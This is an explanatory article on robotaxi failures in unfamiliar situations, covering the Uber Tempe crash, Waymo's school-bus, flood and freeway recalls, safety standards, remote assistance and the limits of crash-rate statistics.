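An alarm prevents a collision only if the car then does something safe. Suppose a robotaxi, a taxi with no driver on board, slides into a lorry on a frosty morning. Its software may have had no measure of grip, may have misread that measure or given it too little weight, or may have detected the ice and kept driving. Each failure needs a different repair, although from outside they can all look like a car meeting something new. Accident investigators and regulators have documented several incidents in enough detail to distinguish these failures.

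### The Tempe crash of 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and had street lights. The car was driving itself at about 45 mph (20 m/s), with a human operator in the driver's seat. Its sensors first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 110 m away.

This reconstructed timeline of what the software did next comes from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US.

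| Seconds before impact | Classification of the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
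| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from the goal it assumed for that kind of object. Whenever it changed the object's classification, it discarded the earlier positions. Suppose an object is 6.0 m to the left of the car's lane, and half a second later it is 5.3 m away. The two positions give a sideways speed of 1.4 m/s, so the object will reach the lane in less than four seconds. The second position alone gives no speed, and the software treated an object with no earlier positions as stationary. The woman kept walking, but the software restarted the calculation each time it reclassified her.

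When the software kept one label long enough to use the woman's earlier positions, it assumed the wrong goal for her, because it expected vehicles and bicycles to follow their lane. It assumed no goal for pedestrians away from a crossing. It could still predict from their speed that they would cross, but only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians, and it never classified the woman as one. The NTSB found that the design did not account for people who cross the road outside crossings.

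Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and pedestrians and bicycles were both familiar, though a person pushing a bicycle may have been less so. The variable that mattered was the woman's sideways motion, which the software could have calculated from data it threw away. The software also labelled her "other", its category for unfamiliar things, several times. This did not make the car more careful, because the software assumed that an "other" object would stay where it was and disregarded it unless it was directly in the car's path.

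The car still had room to stop 2.5 seconds before the impact, with about 48 m left. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and made it build up gradually, so a stop from this speed would have taken about 42 m. When the software calculated that a collision was coming, only about 22 m remained. It then delayed braking for one second, because Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an unavoidable collision less severe.

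Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Equipment already on sale in 2018 could therefore probably have prevented the collision or slowed the car before impact.

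The NTSB found that the probable cause was that the operator wasn't watching the road because she was distracted by her phone, and it attributed several contributing factors to Uber's inadequate safety culture. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes. According to Fortune (2019), the company told investigators that the new version would have identified the pedestrian and braked more than four seconds before the impact. That may be true, but the engineers already knew what the new version had to detect when they wrote it.

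### School buses

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs robotaxis with nobody behind the wheel. Like any vehicle manufacturer in the US, it has to report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Waymo owns the cars, so it usually carries out a recall by sending them new software. It also writes the recall reports, so the explanations in them of what went wrong are the company's own.

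Drivers in every US state must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In December 2025 Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles that could stop for such a bus and then drive on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a feature meant to keep robotaxis from obstructing vehicles with priority, including buses. In August 2025 a new release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes calculated that the waiting robotaxi was in the way and moved it to make room.

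The software responded correctly to the bus at first, then gave the flashing lights less weight than a mistaken prediction. The shift came from Waymo's own update, which changed one part of the software in a way that disrupted another, and not from any change in school buses. A school bus picking up children is a predictable sight on an American street, yet Waymo's co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana called a robotaxi's drive around a stopped school bus that September an "edge case", Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*.

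Waymo finished updating the cars on 17 November. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, claimed that they now did better than human drivers around school buses, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). But the school district in Austin, Texas, said that Waymo had received its 20th citation of the school year by 1 December, after the update, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). The district also said that Waymo had refused to stop running during the hours when children board and leave the buses.

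On 12 January 2026 another robotaxi in Austin passed a school bus, for a different reason. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. It sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who advises driverless cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the bus.

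In this case the car stopped and sent the right question to a person, who answered it incorrectly. A better design might treat the answer as evidence instead of an order. Suppose the software estimates a 90% chance that the bus is loading children, and assistants answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. After a "No", the odds that the bus is loading are 9 × 0.02/0.98, or about 0.18 to 1, which is a chance of about 16%. That is far too high for the car to drive past, so it could check with a second person or wait until the bus leaves.

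On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the 2025 update had worked. NHTSA said most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo installed it. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* puts the number of vehicles at 2,895 and quotes Waymo's reply that it has received no citations since March 2026. The later incidents prove that the update did not end the problem, but it may still have helped. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the fix, and the period after it was much longer, so more incidents could have happened in that period even if they had become less frequent. The January case also shows that a robotaxi could still pass a bus for a reason the update was not designed to address.

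### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed". The Washington Times (2026) reports that the flood swept the car away but nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles.

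This car detected the hazard but responded wrongly. Slowing down would save a car on ice, but in a flood it only delays the car's entry into deep water. A fallback for floods has to make the car stop before the water or turn round. This weakens the case for novelty detection, which rests on the hope that one cautious action will work in many unexpected situations.

Whether a car should cross or stop depends on the water's depth, because water lifts the car and reduces the load on its tyres. Suppose a car has a mass of 2,200 kg and an underside measuring 4.5 m by 1.8 m. Until water leaks in, each centimetre of water above the underside supports about 81 kg. At 15 cm above the underside, the tyres carry only 45% of the car's weight and can supply only that share of the usual friction. At about 27 cm, the car floats. A camera records only the surface, which may look much the same whether the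 water is 5 cm or 50 cm deep. Depth therefore has the same role here as grip had for the dry-road model. Engineers might be able to calculate it using a detailed map, since the water's edge marks its level and the map could give the height of the road beneath.

On the day of the incident, Waymo began using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. This did not involve measuring the water's depth. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter dated 11 May, describes these measures as an interim remedy and the final remedy as still under development.

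A storm in Atlanta tested the interim remedy on 20 May. Waymo told the AJC that the streets flooded before the weather service issued a flood advisory (*Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods*, 2026). The newspaper's videographer Rachael Knudsen got stuck three times in one ride. The car first pulled over into a flooded car park. It then drove into a flooded road at normal speed, and later took the deeper of two lanes under a bridge while other cars got through on the left. Her account suggests that the software either missed the water or had no good estimate of its depth, which would be a different failure from the one in San Antonio.

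The storm caught human drivers too, and FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car* describes ordinary cars completely under water. By 25 May Waymo had suspended service in six cities, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026). In November another storm left several robotaxis stuck on flooded streets in San Francisco, and Waymo paused service there, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*.

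### Closed lanes on freeways

When Waymo began offering freeway rides in 2025, one of its engineering directors told Baron that construction and police activity can be different there than on city streets. So the company knew about both hazards before its cars had trouble with them.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles and lists 13 cases in which a Waymo robotaxi entered a freeway construction zone. Six happened in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April 2026, when cars drove past ramp-closure signs. Waymo says the software did not recognise the signs. The other seven happened in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, when cars drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo says that in these cases the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both.

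The Phoenix cars misread signs and cones, which should have been familiar to the software. In the Bay Area the software may have recognised the cones but given them too little weight, much as it had with the school bus's flashing lights. A novelty detector would probably have helped little if nothing in the scene looked unusual. In June, Waymo decided on a remedy that addresses both explanations. It improves recognition of construction zones, gives them more weight relative to other hazards, and makes the car slow down when it may be in one.

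Waymo returned to the freeways on 25 June. On 5 November three of its cars drove into a construction zone near San Francisco, and the next day another tried to get past police vehicles holding back traffic, as Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets. It said the November construction-zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

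California wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before it lifts the ban, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo will struggle to produce that evidence by replaying old cases, because it had already corrected the software after 13 incidents and three cars still entered the next closure. This might be because road crews set out cones and signs in different ways, or it might be because of a fault that has little to do with recognising them.

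### Hazards without a fault

Uber's system reported no sensor or system failure on the night of the Tempe crash. Every part worked as specified, but the specification was inadequate. Car engineers have a separate standard for such hazards, ISO 21448, published in 2022. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning the absence of unreasonable risk when nothing has broken but the design is inadequate for the situation. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a failed chip.

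Under ISO 21448, developers sort driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. For a known hazard, such as a flooded road, developers can improve the design or restrict where the car may go. They have to search for unknown hazards, using simulations, test drives and records from cars in service, until they have good reason to think the remaining risk is acceptably small. The estimate of unseen kinds of situation from those that have occurred only once can help them judge this, provided that the next year's driving resembles the last.

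The standard gives developers a procedure for finding missing variables but doesn't identify them. It would prompt a team to ask what happens when a person crosses the road away from a crossing, and a team that asked this in 2017 might have found the discarded positions. But someone still has to think of the question, or a test has to reveal the problem by chance. The school-bus defect arose from two features that were each reasonable alone. With 100 such features, developers would have 4,950 pairs to check, in every kind of traffic, after each update.

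### Restricting where and when cars run

Waymo's interim flood remedy narrowed its cars' operational design domain, the conditions in which they are allowed to drive. This required no improvement in perception, because the software doesn't need to judge the depth of water when the cars are off the road. Waymo could apply the change to the whole fleet on the day of the incident.

However, a restriction also depends on a variable, the forecast, which stands in for deep water much as running wipers stood in for a wet road. Forecasts and deep water usually go together, but Atlanta flooded before the advisory arrived, and a burst water main can flood a street on a sunny day. Waymo did not answer when the AJC asked how a robotaxi would respond to that. A company can broaden the restriction by keeping cars off the road whenever heavy rain is possible, but it then loses many safe journeys, and the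 cars still need a way to detect water that nobody forecast.

Uber's test car also had an operational design domain. It could drive itself only on routes the company had mapped in advance, at up to 45 mph, and not in heavy rain or snow. The crash happened within all of those limits. The danger came from a pedestrian's behaviour, which the limits on roads and weather did not cover.

### Remote help and the power cut

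A car that can't resolve a situation can ask a remote assistant. People can recognise many things that a model can't and use knowledge that no designer put into the software. In Atlanta, an assistant twice reversed Knudsen's car out of the water. But the car has to notice that it needs help, and the January school-bus case shows that the assistant's answer can be wrong.

Help may also run out when many cars need it at once. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco caused Waymo cars to halt in the middle of city streets. A power cut turns off the traffic lights across a whole district, so hundreds of cars can face the same problem within minutes. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars on the road, each car needs help once every two hours, and an assistant takes one minute to help. The company then needs about eight assistants at a time. If a power cut means every car needs help every five minutes,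 the company needs 200 assistants, and with fewer, cars have to wait wherever they have stopped.

Whatever triggered the stops in San Francisco, the cars' fallback of stopping in the lane created its own hazard. One stopped robotaxi is a nuisance, but dozens can block a road that fire engines need. Semafor mentions a similar event in China in April 2026, when at least a hundred of Baidu's self-driving taxis stopped in traffic. Even if a fallback is safe for one car, developers need to test it with the whole fleet using it at once, and cars need a way to reach the kerb without help.

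### Looking where an object would change the plan

A car has limited computing power, so it can't examine every part of every picture in full detail. Most methods decide where to look closely based on what the picture shows, which is little help with an object that the first, coarse look missed. *Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proposes using the planner, the part of the software that chooses the car's action, to decide where to look. Similarly, a driver about to change lanes checks the blind spot even if there is no sign of a car there, because a car would change the manoeuvre.

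Their method first runs a detector on a low-resolution copy of the picture. This gives a set of objects S, and the planner chooses an action π(S), such as "keep going" or "brake hard". The software then adds a hypothetical object oₓ at one position x after another and checks whether the action changes. The positions that matter are those where

π(S ∪ {oₓ}) ≠ π(S)

The software examines those parts of the picture at high resolution. It also rechecks the detections that led to the current action, since one of them may be false. If the action changes, it repeats the process until the action stops changing.

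To see which positions matter, suppose a car at 20 m/s slows down when an obstacle requires a deceleration of at least 2 m/s², and brakes hard when one requires at least 5 m/s². Stopping for a stationary object d metres ahead requires a deceleration of v²/(2d) = 200/d m/s². If the road looks clear, an object anywhere within 100 m would change what the car does. If the car is already slowing down, only an object within 40 m would, and if it is already braking hard, no object would. An object on the far pavement wouldn't change the car's action in any of these cases, so the software can leave that part of the picture blurred.

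On three collections of driving pictures, the method chose the same action as processing the whole picture at high resolution in 97.5% to 98.7% of cases, while processing 22% to 27% as many pixels. Shrinking the whole picture until it needed the same amount of computation as the method corrected 7 to 9 percentage points fewer of the low-resolution detector's wrong actions. For certain simple planners, Pham Cong and colleagues prove that the action will always match. The proof assumes that the detector finds the same things in a cut-out as in the whole picture, and that the cut-outs cover every object that matters. Real pictures meet these conditions only approximately, and the car doesn't check whether they hold while it is driving.

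"Unseen" here means missed at low resolution. If the detector treats a mattress as background even at full resolution, the method will repeat that mistake. It would also have done little in the best-documented incidents, because Uber's software had detected the woman but predicted her path wrongly, and the San Antonio car had detected the water. Higher resolution might have helped the cars that missed the ramp signs in Phoenix, if they missed them only because the signs were too small in the picture and if the planner was designed to respond to such signs.

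Asking what would change the plan is useful even when an object is completely hidden. In January 2026 a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, hit a child near a school. The child had got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly in front of it, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), which summarises the NTSB's preliminary findings. The robotaxi was travelling at 17 mph and braked, and the child reported minor injuries. Even if it reacts instantly, a car on a dry road needs about 4.2 m to stop from that speed, compared with about 1.5 m from 10 mph. Pham Cong and colleagues cite planners that allow for a hypothetical road user in places the sensors can't see. Such a planner might slow down beside a queue outside a school before any child appears, but if it slowed beside every parked car, it would drive slowly through most of the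 city.

### What the crash record covers

Waymo's overall safety record is good. In December 2025 the company claimed 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the cities where it operates, and 92% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) notes that independent analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that the cars are safer than human drivers. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026) reports that by November 2026 Waymo was claiming 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries.

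A Los Angeles Times analysis of federal data, reported in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), found that Waymo's crashes per million miles are falling. Crashes involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year, but the company had also put many more cars on the road.

These rates include unfamiliar situations as well as routine miles. If those situations had often led to serious crashes, the cars' advantage over human drivers would be smaller. This is a strong argument against judging robotaxis by a few alarming videos.

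But an average crash rate can hide a rare hazard. Suppose human drivers have 20 serious crashes per 100 million miles and robotaxis have 1.8, or 91% fewer. If a new hazard adds one serious crash per 100 million miles, robotaxis still have 86% fewer than human drivers. At the 2 million miles a week that NHTSA gave for Waymo in 2025, the fleet would take about a year to drive 100 million miles. On average, it would have one crash from the new hazard in that time, but it could easily have none or two by chance.

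Crash rates also leave out dangerous behaviour that doesn't cause a crash. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus defect, so the defect had no effect on the crash rate, even though a child was still in the road in one of the Austin incidents. And the rates cover only the conditions in which the cars drove. When Waymo suspends its service during a storm, the crash data don't show how the cars would have handled flooding.

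Cars that share software also tend to fail together, whereas if one human driver misreads a row of cones, the next may read them correctly. The 13 construction-zone incidents in the June recall fell on only three dates, with seven on a single day, so they are closer to three independent observations than to 13. For the same reason, a good record over many miles on ordinary days is weaker evidence than it appears of how the fleet will perform on the first day that all its cars meet the same unfamiliar road.
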